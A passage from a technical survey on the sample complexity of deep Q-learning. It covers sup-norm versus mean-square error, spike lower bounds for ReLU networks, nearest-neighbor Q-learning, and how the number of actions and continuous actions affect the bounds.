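|A| × ( 1 + log λ/log(1/ν) + 1/(1 − ν) ).

With λ = 1 and ν = 0.99, this is 101 times |A|. The number of transitions grows with the square of this quantity, so 6.4 × 10⁵ becomes 6.5 × 10⁹. The bound also gains a term of order Rτ/((1 − γ)NT), where τ is the time until the starting point's influence on the trajectory falls to 1/(NT).

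In this version, the main error term falls as 1/√(NT), compared with 1/√N for independent data. Dependent observations can't be more informative than the same number of independent ones, so N probably has a different meaning here, perhaps the number of transitions in one round. Zhang and colleagues give only the part of the proof that bounds the gradient error.

### How a later survey reads the result

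Rawat and Rust's survey of dynamic discrete choice (the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions) presents the theorem as a convergence result for DQN with stochastic gradient steps. They write the rate as ‖Q(W⁽ᵀ⁾) − Q\*‖∞ = Oₚ(1/√N), meaning that the error is of order 1/√N with high probability, and name realizability as the notable condition. They then describe DQN as convergent without mentioning that the theorem also requires a start near W\*, independent minibatches and a prescribed exploration schedule. A reader could conclude that DQN converges from ordinary random weights, which the theorem doesn't cover.

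In a footnote, Rawat and Rust stress that the sup-norm guarantee relies on realizability, and they cite 2026 work by van der Laan and Kallus that relaxes the assumptions for evaluating a fixed policy. That method weights each transition in the regression by the ratio of how often the evaluated policy visits its state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data. In the two-state problem where fitted Q-iteration diverged, the policy spends all its time in the second state, so the regression would count only that state. The best fit becomes v = 0.9w instead of v = 1.08w, and the estimates converge.

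In exchange, the guarantee is weaker, because it bounds only the root-mean-square error over the states that the evaluated policy visits. The estimates also converge to the fixed point of an operator that applies the Bellman operator and then projects the result onto the function class. This fixed point generally differs from the true Q-function if the class doesn't contain the true Q-function.

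## Getting from small average error to small error everywhere

Most theorems for networks so far bound the average error, which can be small even when the error in a tiny region is large. To bound the largest error, we also need a reason why this can't happen.

### A spike that the data miss

A small ReLU network can produce such a spike in the running example. For each of the eight sensors, three hidden units build a tent, a function that equals 1 at some reading cᵢ and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.05. A unit in the second hidden layer outputs

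max(0, sum of the eight tents − 7),

which is positive only where all eight tents are positive. The last layer multiplies this by 10. The result is a spike of height 10 at the point c, inside a cube with sides of 0.1.

This cube takes up one hundred-millionth of the state space. If we add the spike to a perfect estimate, the largest error is 10, but the root-mean-square error under uniform data is at most 10 × √(10⁻⁸) = 0.001. A million uniformly drawn states all miss the cube with 99% probability, and when they do, the training loss is the same with or without the spike.

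### Converting one error into the other

The spike is steep, so we can bound its height if we know how steep the error can be. Let e be the difference between an estimate and the truth, and let M be its Lipschitz constant, the most that e can change per unit of distance. We measure the distance between two states by the largest difference in any one sensor's reading. Suppose |e| reaches E at some state. Within a distance of E/(2M) from that state, |e| is at least E/2. Even if the state is at a corner of the cube, this region has a volume of at least (E/(2M))ᵈ, provided E is at most 2M.

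Let p be the smallest density of the data at any state and action, so p = 1/4 for uniform data over the cube and four actions. The mean-square error η² is then at least p × (E/2)² × (E/(2M))ᵈ, and solving for E gives

E ≤ 2 × ( Mᵈη²/p )^(1/(d+2)).

The sup-norm error therefore scales as the root-mean-square error to the power 2/(d + 2). For d = 8 the power is 1/5, so halving the sup-norm error requires reducing the root-mean-square error by a factor of 32. The height of a pyramid-shaped error with slope M scales with its root-mean-square size by exactly this power, so no proof that uses only M and p can improve the exponent.

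With M = 10 in the running example, guaranteeing that the largest error is at most 0.5 requires a root-mean-square error of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If we convert the root-mean-square error to a bound on the largest error in every round of fitted Q-iteration, we can use the sup-norm recursion and don't need a concentrability coefficient. But the largest error in each of the 36 rounds can then be at most 0.025, which requires a root-mean-square error of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. At the rate of 10 × n^(−1/6) assumed earlier for smooth functions, each round needs nearly 10⁸⁹ transitions.

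Smoother errors allow a larger exponent. If the error has smoothness s, the exponent is 2s/(2s + d), so for s = 2 and d = 8, cutting the average error eightfold is enough to halve the bound on the largest error. But ReLU networks have kinks, so a bound on the slope is usually the most we can hope for.

### Why the slope is hard to bound

The slope of the error is at most the slope of the network plus the slope of the function it should match. The second part follows from the environment. Shah and Xie (2018), in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors*, show that Q\* has a slope of at most

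C = M_r + γV_max M_p,

where M_r is the slope of the reward, V_max the largest possible value, and M_p a measure of how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the current one. If the next state is the current one plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, total probability shifts by about 8 per unit of distance, and C is about 72 + M_r in the running example. The same bound holds for TQ in every round if the estimates stay within V_max, however steep Q itself is.

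Computing the slope of the trained network exactly is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and the usual bound multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices. For two hidden layers of 64 units and weights of size 0.5, this bound is about 1,450. That is the true slope if all the weights are positive, but with random signs most contributions cancel and a typical slope is about 11. For d = 8, the permitted root-mean-square error shrinks as 1/M⁴, where M is the bound on the slope, so using 1,450 instead of 11 makes the requirement more than 200 million times stricter.

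Measuring the slope at many sampled states gives only a lower bound on the largest slope, and it can miss the same spikes that the training data missed. One can also limit the slope during training, but the network may then be unable to fit Q\*.

### An exact fit does not rule out spikes

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, prove that knowing a network of a certain size equals the target exactly is not enough to replace a slope bound. Their learner knows the architecture and a limit on the weights. It can choose each point at which to query the unknown network based on the earlier answers, receives exact values, and has unlimited computing time.

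Let L be the number of weight matrices, at least three, so that the network has L − 1 hidden layers. If the hidden layers are 3d units wide and no weight exceeds c in size, then a learner that guarantees a sup-norm error of ε for every such network needs at least

m ≥ ( c^L × (3d)^(L−1) / (1536 dε) )ᵈ

queries. For d = 8, ε = 0.5, c = 2 and three hidden layers of 24 units, this is 2.8 × 10¹² queries for a network with 1,441 parameters. One more hidden layer multiplies the bound by 48⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹³. Halving ε multiplies it by 256.

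The proof uses spikes like the one above. Suppose the learner's m queries all return zero. If we divide the cube into more than m cells, at least one cell contains no query, and the unknown network could be zero everywhere or have a spike in that cell. The learner has to return the same answer in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least half the height of the spike. Choosing the queries at random doesn't help much, because with 2m cells at least half always contain no query.

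The network's slope limits how tall a spike can be in so small a cell. Each layer can multiply the slope by up to c times its width, so the steepest network in the class has a slope S of order c^L × (3d)^(L−1). In a cell with sides of m^(−1/d), a spike can reach a height of about S × m^(−1/d). Setting this equal to ε gives m = (S/ε)ᵈ, which is the form of the theorem. This m grows with depth because deeper networks can have steeper spikes, and with dimension because there are more cells of a given width where a spike could be.

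Berner and colleagues also get an upper bound by querying the function on a grid and treating it as constant in each cell. This bound has the same powers of ε and c as the lower bound, but for d = 8 it is about 10⁴⁰ times as large. They expect neither bound to be optimal.

Stronger limits on the weights help at moderate accuracy. If each weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most c, the lower bound for d = 8, ε = 0.5 and three hidden layers is less than one query for c up to 7.4. But the bound still contains the factor ε⁻ᵈ, which dominates when ε is small enough.

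For mean-square error, by contrast, standard results give sample sizes that grow only polynomially with the size of the network.

Berner and colleagues trained networks to imitate 40 randomly drawn networks with one or three inputs, using between 100 and 100,000 samples. Across 8,640 training runs, the largest error was clearly above the average errors. With one input, it seemed to level off as the sample grew. In one example with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the root-mean-square error 0.00039, because the target had spikes between the samples. This factor of seven is mild compared with the theorem's result for the worst network in the class. It is not known whether typical networks are as hard to learn. The experiments also estimate the largest error from random test points, which, like the training samples, can miss spikes.

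The lower bound also applies to Q-learning under realizability. If every action leads to a state where all later rewards are zero, then Q\* equals the reward function, which can be any network in the class.

### Training against the worst nearby point

Another way to rule out spikes is to change what training minimizes. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*, explains why ordinary least-squares training of deep networks is hard to analyze in sup norm. Kernel and wavelet methods estimate a weighted sum of known functions, so accurate weights imply an accurate estimate everywhere. Training a deep network changes the functions as well as the weights, so this argument no longer works.

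Imaizumi's method builds on adversarial training, which evaluates the network at the worst point within a distance h of each data point. Suppose the error is E at some state. Every data point within h of that state then contributes at least E² to the average. These points make up at least a fraction phᵈ of the data, where p is again the lowest density, so

E² ≤ (average of the largest squared error within h) / (phᵈ).

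This conversion needs no slope bound. With h fixed, E shrinks at the same rate as the square root of that average, whereas under the slope argument with d = 8 it shrinks only as the fifth root of that square root.

However, standard adversarial training is flawed because it compares the network's output at the shifted point with the target observed at the original point. Suppose half the data lie at x = 0.4, where the true value is 0, and half at x = 0.5, where it is 1. With h = 0.125, training compares the output at each location with both targets, so the best the network can do is output 1/2 at both. The error stays at 1/2 no matter how much data we collect. Imaizumi proves that this kind of inconsistency can occur with any network architecture.

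The correction estimates the target at the shifted point as well, using a simpler method such as averaging the nearest neighbors. The network then trains against this preliminary estimate at the worst nearby point. For a function with smoothness s, the sup-norm error falls as n^(−s/(2s+d)) up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The corollary sets width times depth to order n^(2s/(2s+d)), but balancing the terms in the theorem gives n^(d/(4s+2d)), which matches only when d = 4s.

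The theorem requires the preliminary estimate to converge in sup norm at the optimal rate, so the difficult part of the guarantee comes from this simpler method. The network's bound is also weaker than the preliminary estimate's by a factor of order h⁻ᵈ. At h = 1/8, the value in Imaizumi's experiments, and d = 8, this factor is about 17 million. Someone who only wants a guarantee could use the preliminary estimate without the network.

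The experiments are more encouraging. Imaizumi fitted three functions with one, two and seven inputs, using 400 to 1,600 samples. The corrected method reduced the largest error steadily in almost all cases, while least squares improved more slowly or not at all. Standard adversarial training sometimes did as well as the corrected method. Imaizumi measured the largest error over 10,000 random points, which is a small sample for seven dimensions.

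One could use the corrected method in every round of fitted Q-iteration and then apply the sup-norm recursion. The theorem assumes independent data. Like the theorem of Halgryn and colleagues, it also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the input.

### Q-learning with a guarantee at every state

Shah and Xie apply nearest-neighbor averaging directly to Q-learning and prove a sup-norm bound for data from a single trajectory. Their algorithm covers the state space with balls of radius h and stores one value per ball and action. It works in passes:

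1. The agent follows its exploration policy until it has tried every action in every ball.
2. For each ball and action, the algorithm averages the targets of all transitions that started there during the pass.
3. It moves every stored value part of the way toward its average, with a step size of 1/(1 + (1 − γ)k) in pass k.
4. It resets the counts and starts the next pass.

To evaluate a state between the centers, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the stored values nearby. Averaging can't increase the largest gap between two Q-functions, so applying the Bellman operator and then averaging still shrinks the sup-norm error by a factor of γ. Least-squares regression can increase this gap, which is why fitted Q-iteration can diverge with a linear class.

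Averaging over a ball of radius h causes an error of at most Ch, where C is the slope bound for Q\*, and feedback through the targets multiplies this error by the horizon H. A second error of the same size arises because the transitions in a ball don't start exactly at its center. Choosing h = ε/(4HC) keeps their sum to at most ε/2, which leaves the other ε/2 for noise.

With high probability, the sup-norm error is then at most ε after

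T = constant × L_h × V_max³H⁴/ε³

transitions, up to logarithms. Here L_h is the covering time, the expected length of a pass. If the environment is noisy enough to spread the agent over the whole cube within a few steps, random exploration has a covering time of order ε⁻ᵈ up to logarithms, and the total is Õ(1/ε^(d+3)). The exploration policy may change over time, and exact ε-greedy is allowed because each update waits for full coverage.

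Other environments can have enormous covering times, as in the corridor where ε-greedy exploration fails. Shah and Xie give the example of a chain of states where the covering time is enormous under every policy, because the agent returns to the start with probability 1/2 at every step.

In the running example, even a slope of 10 requires h = 0.00125, and therefore 400⁸, or about 6.6 × 10²⁰, balls. The theorem requires nonnegative rewards, so we add 1 to every reward. T is then about 2 × 10³⁰ transitions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

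Shah and Xie also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) transitions in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof in *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* uses an environment where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. Q\* is then the expected reward plus a constant, so learning Q\* is as hard as estimating an unknown function from noisy observations at random points. For functions of limited slope, the bump argument given earlier for smooth functions gives this rate.

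Zhao and Lai (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors*, remove the remaining factor of 1/ε. Their offline method stores the whole trajectory and repeatedly recomputes each target from the k nearest transitions for each action, with k of order T^(2/(d+2)). Their online method computes each target once and uses only recent transitions, about the latest 9% at γ = 0.9 and d = 8. Both need Õ(1/ε^(d+2)) transitions, so at d = 8 halving the error takes 1,024 times the data instead of 2,048. These bounds apply to bounded state spaces. In unbounded spaces, some states are always too rare to learn, so they bound an average error instead. The theorem giving the online method's sup-norm bound cites the conditions for unbounded spaces, which must be a mistake.

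The extra factor may come from Shah and Xie's proof rather than their algorithm. Zhao and Lai attribute it to the algorithm discarding its samples after each pass, but the stored values retain what earlier passes contributed, and with the same step sizes, tabular Q-learning needs only about H⁵/ε² iterations. If the tabular analysis carries over, Shah and Xie's algorithm also needs only about 1/ε^(d+2) transitions.

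The published horizon factors are H^(d+7) for Shah and Xie and H^(d+2) or H^(d+3) for Zhao and Lai. Shah and Xie treat C as fixed in their factor, but C contains V_max and so grows with the horizon when transitions depend on the state, which can add another d powers of H. Zhao and Lai's unspecified constants may depend on the horizon in a similar way.

### How a bound can be linear in the dimension

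Zhang and colleagues contrast the linear dependence on d in their sup-norm theorem with the exponential dependence in earlier work. The lower bounds above rule out such a result for general smooth functions, and even for general networks of known size. The difference lies in what each theorem assumes about the target:

| Assumption about the target | Samples for average error ε | Samples for largest error ε |
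| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited slope | about 1/ε^(d+2) | about 1/ε^(d+2) |
| Equals a ReLU network of known size with bounded weights | polynomial in network size and 1/ε | at least of order 1/εᵈ, even without noise |
| Also starts near the right weights, with positive curvature | about 1/ε² | about 1/ε² |

The first two rows show that, for functions of limited slope, controlling the largest error takes about as much data as controlling the average error. For networks, which have few parameters but can be very steep, controlling the largest error takes more data.

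Exact fit can't be what makes the problem easy, because the hard cases of Berner and colleagues satisfy it.

The starting condition excludes most of the hard cases. Initial weights close to those of a spike network already encode roughly where the spike is. For a network with 4,608 weights, starting at a distance from W\* of at most 1.6% of the length of W\* supplies about six bits of information per weight, or more than 27,000 bits in total, before the agent observes any transitions.

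The curvature condition excludes spikes in regions that the data rarely cover. If a unit produces a spike in a cube with sides of 0.1, its incoming weights affect the output on at most 10⁻⁸ of the states under uniform data. If the unit's inputs are of order 1, then ρ, the curvature in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, is at most of order 10⁻⁸. The required buffer grows as 1/ρ², so the spike multiplies it by 10¹⁶. For a spike of width w, this factor is w^(−2d), so the buffer again grows exponentially with dimension. The bound is linear in d only if ρ stays fixed as d grows.

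The two results also cover largely different networks, since the lower bound of Berner and colleagues needs at least two hidden layers and the curvature argument of Zhang and colleagues is sound only for one. The difficulty remains with one hidden layer, because a single ReLU unit can be zero everywhere on the d-dimensional cube except near one of its 2ᵈ corners.

Curvature is the easiest of these assumptions to examine. One can compute the gradients of the trained network's outputs on held-out transitions, average their outer products, and find the smallest eigenvalue, separately for each layer if there are several. There must be at least as many transitions as weights; otherwise this eigenvalue is zero. Detecting a curvature of 10⁻⁸ from a spike takes well over 10⁸ transitions. The eigenvalue is computed at the trained weights, so it is informative about W\* only if those weights are close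 to W\*.

Experimenters can confirm the starting condition only if they know W\*, which they do only in tests where the target is a network they built. However, a large Bellman residual at a single state-action pair, estimated from repeated simulations, is enough to refute the condition, because a start near W\* implies small residuals everywhere.

An exact fit is also easier to rule out than to confirm. In a deterministic environment, a network that equals Q\* has zero Bellman residual on every transition. If some loss remains after long training, either no network in the class fits exactly or training got stuck, and trying larger networks and new starting weights can help tell which. Zero loss on the training data doesn't confirm an exact fit, because the network may still have a spike that the data missed.

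## Working out how the number of actions enters

The running example has four actions. With sixteen, the theorems would require between 4 and 4,096 times as much data, depending on the theorem. Most of this spread is due to the proofs rather than to Q-learning. To see which part is unavoidable, we write A for the number of actions |A| and trace how it enters a bound.

### Sharing the data among the actions

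An agent that chooses uniformly at random among A actions tries each one in 1/A of its transitions, so it needs A times as many transitions as it would with one action. Under ε-greedy exploration, each action that the agent doesn't currently prefer gets only ε/A of the transitions. At ε = 0.1, this is 2.5% with four actions and 0.6% with sixteen.

Learning takes far longer in the 20-step corridor, where random behavior succeeds about once in A²⁰ attempts. Going from four actions to sixteen raises the expected number of attempts from about 10¹² to about 10²⁴. Theorems with a fixed data distribution avoid this problem by assuming good coverage.

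However, coverage itself depends on the number of actions, A. A policy that always chooses the same action takes it A times as often as it appears in data with uniformly distributed actions. The density ratio w is then A on a fraction 1/A of the data and zero elsewhere, so its root mean square, the concentrability coefficient, is √A. Long and colleagues prove that no data distribution can bring the coefficient below √A for every policy, because some action always makes up at most 1/A of the data, and a policy that always takes that action has a coefficient of at least √A.

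They also give an upper bound, which is looser than necessary. If the next state's density is at most B times the density of states in the data, then w is at most BA, and they bound the coefficient by BA too. The argument given earlier for a noisy environment lowers this bound to √(BA).

### Learning one function per action

The analyses of Fan and colleagues, Halgryn and colleagues and Long and colleagues all use a separate function of the state for each action. If a regression on n transitions has an error of n^(−ρ), splitting the transitions evenly among the A actions gives each action n/A transitions and an error of (n/A)^(−ρ). Restoring the original error takes A times as much data, whatever the value of ρ.

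Long and colleagues obtain exactly this factor. Their bound depends on how well the functions can match random signs. The match is of order √nₐ on the nₐ transitions of action a, and these terms sum to at most √(An) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by n gives a squared error of order √(A/n), so the error is of order (A/n)^(1/4). About √(n/A) hidden units per action are enough, since a larger network doesn't help for an action with less data.

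Fan and colleagues measure complexity by the covering number N instead. A list that covers all combinations of A functions has Nᴬ entries, so ln N becomes A ln N. In the notation used for smooth functions, with W nonzero weights per action, the error of a round is

r ≈ W^(−s/d) + √(AW/n).

Balancing the two terms gives (A/n)^(s/(2s+d)), so reaching the same error again takes A times the data. But Fan and colleagues choose W as if each action had all n transitions, which makes the networks too large for their data and gives an estimation error of √A × n^(−s/(2s+d)). The theorem has A instead of √A because the last step of the proof doesn't take the square root of this factor when converting the squared error to the error. The stated bound is still true, but weaker than the one the proof gives.

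The factor √A printed by Halgryn and colleagues, by contrast, is too small. With the network size they prescribe, their argument supports only a factor of A. Their inequality for dependent data squares ln N, so A functions contribute a factor of A² to the squared error and A to the error, but the proof keeps only one factor of A in the squared error. Smaller networks would help here as well. Choosing W to balance W^(−s/d\*) against AW/√n gives an error of order (A²/n)^(s/(2s+2d\*)), so the data needed for a given error would grow as A².

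### The logarithm from a union bound

A sup-norm theorem has to hold for all actions at once. A union bound does this by allowing each action to fail with probability at most δ/A. If the noise has light tails, this adds only ln A to a logarithm already in the bound. In the table with 1,000 states, going from four actions to sixteen increases L by 1.4, from about 32, so each entry needs about 4% more updates, and there are four times as many entries.

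Fan and colleagues also add log A to the number of target updates after which the starting error is negligible. This term seems unnecessary, because their statistical error grows with A, so the starting error falls below it sooner when there are more actions. For a fixed target error, the number of updates needed doesn't depend on A, because the Bellman operator shrinks the sup-norm error by a factor of γ for any number of actions.

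### Why the largest estimate is too high

The overestimate that two identical actions cause in a table grows with the number of actions. Suppose all actions have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a Gaussian error X with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any λ > 0,

exp(λ × E max X) ≤ E exp(λ max X) ≤ A × exp(λ²σ²/2),

where the second step replaces the exponential of the maximum by the sum over all actions. Taking logarithms and choosing λ = √(2 ln A)/σ gives

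E max X ≤ σ√(2 ln A).

For independent errors the true average grows at the same rate. With σ = 0.5 the numbers are these:

| Actions | Average excess of the largest estimate | Bound σ√(2 ln A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.86 |

The excess then spreads through the targets. If every state has equally good actions and each round brings new errors, an excess of b per round builds up to 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 9b, which is 4.6 for four actions and 7.9 for sixteen. To keep this total below 0.5, σ must be at most 0.054 with four actions and 0.031 with sixteen. If each estimate is an average of independent draws, sixteen actions need 2.9 times as many draws per action as four do, and about 12 times as many in total.

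In tabular Q-learning, going from one action to two multiplies the number of steps needed in the worst case by a factor of the horizon. Further actions add much less, because the excess grows only like √(log A).

A sup-norm bound needs no separate term for this effect, because the largest estimate can't exceed the largest true value by more than the largest error. The union bound already covers that error, so adding both logarithms would count it twice.

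The excess is also much smaller when one action is clearly best. If its value is 2 higher than each of three others, and σ is still 0.5, the average excess is below 0.002. Errors that all actions share create no excess, since they shift every estimate equally. DQN can have such errors because its outputs for different actions use the same hidden layers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* shows that if all true values are equal, and the errors add up to zero and have a mean square of c², the largest estimate is too high by at least c/√(A − 1). This lower bound decreases with A, but it doesn't contradict the table, because it describes the most favorable arrangement of errors, in which one estimate is far too low and the others are all slightly too high. This arrangement is rare when the errors are independent.

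That paper's remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. If the two networks' errors are independent, the evaluation is not too high on average. Zhang and colleagues use Double DQN in their test on Pong, although their theorem is about the ordinary maximum.

### From a factor in the error to a factor in the data

Suppose a bound on the error has the form c × Aᵇ × n^(−ρ). Setting it equal to a target ε and solving for n gives

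n = (c/ε)^(1/ρ) × A^(b/ρ).

So we have to divide the exponent of A by the exponent of the sample size. When the rate is slow, a small power of A in the error becomes a large power of A in the number of samples needed. The table uses the printed factors, with s = 2 and eight dimensions for the two analyses of smooth functions. It omits logarithms and treats concentrability coefficients as fixed.

| Analysis | Factor in the error | Error falls as | Factor in the data | Data for 16 actions instead of 4 |
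| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table of values | A^(1/2) | n^(−1/2) | A | 4 times |
| Long and colleagues | A^(1/4) | n^(−1/4) | A | 4 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | A | n^(−1/2) | A² | 16 times |
| Halgryn and colleagues | A^(1/2) | n^(−1/10) | A⁵ | 1,024 times |
| Fan and colleagues | A | n^(−1/6) | A⁶ | 4,096 times |

In the error bound of Halgryn and colleagues, the number of actions A contributes the same factor as it does for a table. But the data needed to reach a given error grows as A^(1 + d\*/s), which for s = 2 is A² when the effective dimension d\* is 2 and A⁵ when it is 8. Adding actions therefore increases the data needed by a larger factor when the dimension is higher. At d\* = 8, halving the error takes 1,024 times the data, going from four to sixteen actions also takes 1,024 times the data, and doing both takes about a million times the data.

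The concentrability coefficient can add further powers of A. For the Barron space, Long and colleagues suggest data whose states come from an average of A reference distributions, one per action. Each distribution has a weight of 1/A, and choosing actions uniformly contributes another 1/A, so the density ratio w is of order A². They bound the coefficient by the same order, which gives a factor of A^(9/4) in the error and A⁹ in the amount of data needed. Using the root mean square of w reduces the data factor to A⁵, compared with the linear factor in the table.

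### Which factors are necessary

If the actions are unrelated, learning about one doesn't help the agent learn about the others, so the amount of data needed must grow at least linearly with the number of actions, A. The lower bound for all algorithms in the tabular case, which is of order |S|AH³/ε², confirms this. Choosing the network size to match the amount of data for each action removes the extra powers of A from the one-round bound of Fan and colleagues, and reduces those in the bound of Halgryn and colleagues to A².

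The factor in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues also looks avoidable. It comes from the mismatch between the ε-greedy policy that collects the data and the optimal policy. But if the agent chooses a non-optimal action with probability q, the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to at most 2q, however many actions there are. The mismatch in the visited states depends on how long a wrong choice affects the trajectory, not directly on A.

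Oddly, this factor reduces exploration when there are more actions, because the theorem's exploration probability contains a term proportional to 1/A. In the earlier example, with four actions, the schedule was εₜ = 2eₜ − 1, where eₜ is the weight error. With sixteen actions it becomes εₜ = eₜ/2 − 1, so the agent stops exploring when the weight error falls to 2 instead of 0.5.

The √A in the concentrability coefficient is harder to dismiss. Suppose there are four actions, and each action's estimate is 1 too high in a different quarter of the states and correct in the rest. Each estimate has a root-mean-square error of 0.5, but the largest estimate is 1 too high in every state. With A actions and the same root-mean-square error for each, this arrangement makes the largest estimate 0.5 × √A too high in every state. A bound on mean-square errors can't rule this out, because the greedy policy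 picks the actions with the largest errors.

Combining this √A with the one-round error (A/n)^(1/6) means that the data needed is of order A⁴. If the errors at each state instead behaved like the Gaussian errors above, √(ln A) would replace √A, and the data needed would be of order A(ln A)³. Going from four actions to sixteen would then take 32 times as much data instead of 256 times. The usual regression theorems are not enough to prove that a trained network's errors have such light tails.

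Even the linear factor can be unnecessary when actions are similar. If the sixteen actions are settings of one motor, neighboring settings probably have similar values, so a network that takes the setting as an input can use the same transitions for several actions.

### Hard problems with a linear Q\*

One way to share data is to assume that Q\*(s, a) is a linear function of d known features of the state and action, which leaves only d unknown weights. Several lower bounds show that this assumption isn't enough to get a bound that depends on d and the horizon but not on A. They concern episodes with H steps and apply to every algorithm, not only Q-learning.

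The hard example in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) needs only two actions, but its Q\* is only approximately linear. It is a binary tree with a reward at the end of one of its 2ᴴ paths, so an agent has to try a large share of the paths. Each state-action pair has its own unit vector of features, and any two are nearly orthogonal. Using the features of the correct pair as weights gives 1 for that pair and almost 0 for all others, which is nearly Q\*. For 20 steps and an error of at most 0.1, about 6,000 features are enough, but the tree has about a million paths.

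Exact linearity doesn't remove the difficulty. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, construct a problem where Q\* is exactly linear and the best action is always clearly better than the rest. It uses m unit vectors v₁, …, vₘ in d dimensions, whose inner products are at most 1/4 in size. Random vectors of plus and minus signs, scaled to length 1, show that m can be nearly e^(d/64). There is one action and one state for each vector, and one unknown action k is the best. If the agent takes action j in state i, where j must differ from i, let

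p = vᵢ·vⱼ + 1/2,

which lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Before the last step, the rules are these:

- Action k gives a reward of p and ends the episode.
- Any other action j gives a reward of −p/2, then leads to state j with probability p and otherwise ends the episode.

In state j the best choice is action k, worth vⱼ·vₖ + 1/2. Taking action j in state i is therefore worth

−p/2 + p(vⱼ·vₖ + 1/2) = p × vⱼ·vₖ.

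The formula also holds for action k, because vₖ·vₖ = 1. So Q\* is linear in the known features pvⱼ, with unknown weights vₖ. Action k has value at least 1/4, and every other action has value at most 3/16.

On the last step, every action's reward equals p × vⱼ·vₖ and so depends on vₖ. Before then, the agent can learn about k only by trying k itself, and it survives each step with probability at most 3/4. With d = 1,000 and H = 50, there can be six million actions, and at most about one episode in 1.3 million reaches the last step.

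A simulator that can start at the last step makes this problem easy. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) had already constructed problems that stay hard even with a simulator, but they have no clearly best action and need exponentially many actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability of Optimal Value Functions* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) reduces the number of actions needed to the order of min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), which is ten for d = 10,000 and H = 100 if the constant is 1.

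| Lower bound | Q\* | Access to the environment | Samples are exponential in | Number of actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du and colleagues | nearly linear | episodes | H, if d is large enough | 2 |
| Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári | linear | simulator | d or H, whichever is smaller | exponential in d or H |
| Wang, Wang and Kakade | linear, with a clearly best action | episodes | d or H, whichever is smaller | exponential in d |
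| Weisz, Szepesvári and György | linear | simulator | a power of d or H | min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)) |

The last of these bounds doesn't settle what happens with two or three actions. TensorPlan, a planning method that uses a simulator, needs a number of queries polynomial in (dH/ε)ᴬ when the optimal values of states are linear in known features. For a fixed number of actions, this is polynomial in d and H. But A is in the exponent, so if dH/ε is 1,000, (dH/ε)ᴬ grows from 10¹² for four actions to 10⁴⁸ for sixteen. Weisz, Szepesvári and György extend the guarantee to a linear Q\* if transitions are deterministic.

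This is consistent with the upper bounds for networks, because those bounds assume more than realizability. Concentrability requires data that cover what every policy can reach, and its coefficient is at least √A. Zhang and colleagues assume that training starts near the right weights. In the problem of Wang, Wang and Kakade, any two candidate weight vectors are at least 1.2 apart, so starting within 1.6% of vₖ would reveal the best action immediately.

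### Continuous actions

A robot arm with six motors has a continuum of actions. Limiting each motor to ten settings still leaves a million combinations, so even a bound that grows linearly with the number of actions multiplies the data required by a million. Each Q-learning target also requires a maximum over all actions. Long and colleagues restrict their analysis to finitely many actions because finding the maximum of a general function of many variables from samples suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

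Treating the action as dₐ more input coordinates takes about as many transitions as using a grid of actions. If Q\* has limited slope in the action, a grid needs about 1/ε^dₐ actions for an error of ε. Learning a function of limited slope over d state dimensions takes about 1/ε^(d+2) transitions per action, so the grid takes about 1/ε^(d+dₐ+2) in total. This is the usual rate for a function of d + dₐ variables.

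Noise in the environment can make Q-values depend more smoothly on the state. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) studies systems in continuous time where random noise pushes the state in every direction. The agent holds each action for a time Δt, and the Bellman operator averages values over the possible next states, which smooths out any kinks. For example, averaging |x| over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 turns the kink at zero into a smooth curve with a second derivative of about 8 there.

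Qi proves that one Bellman update gives a function with smoothness 2 + α in the state, for some α between 0 and 1, but only limited slope in the action. The agent chooses its action exactly, so no noise averages over neighboring actions. The network width sufficient for an error of ε over a fixed time span is of order

ε^(−d/(2+α)) × Δt^(−(3+α)d/(2(2+α))) + (εΔt)^(−dₐ).

Smaller time steps increase both terms. The noise has less time to smooth the values, and there are more updates, so the error each one adds must be at most of order εΔt. Approximating a function of limited slope in dₐ variables to that accuracy takes about (εΔt)^(−dₐ) cells, which is the second term.

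With d = 8, α = 1/2, ε = 0.5, Δt = 0.1 and constants set to 1, the first term is about 3.7 million and the second is 20^(dₐ). The second term is negligible for one motor but reaches 64 million for six, and each further motor multiplies it by 20. The network also takes as inputs the previous Q-function's values at a set of sample points. The number of these points is a product of state and action factors, about 10¹⁶ for six motors.

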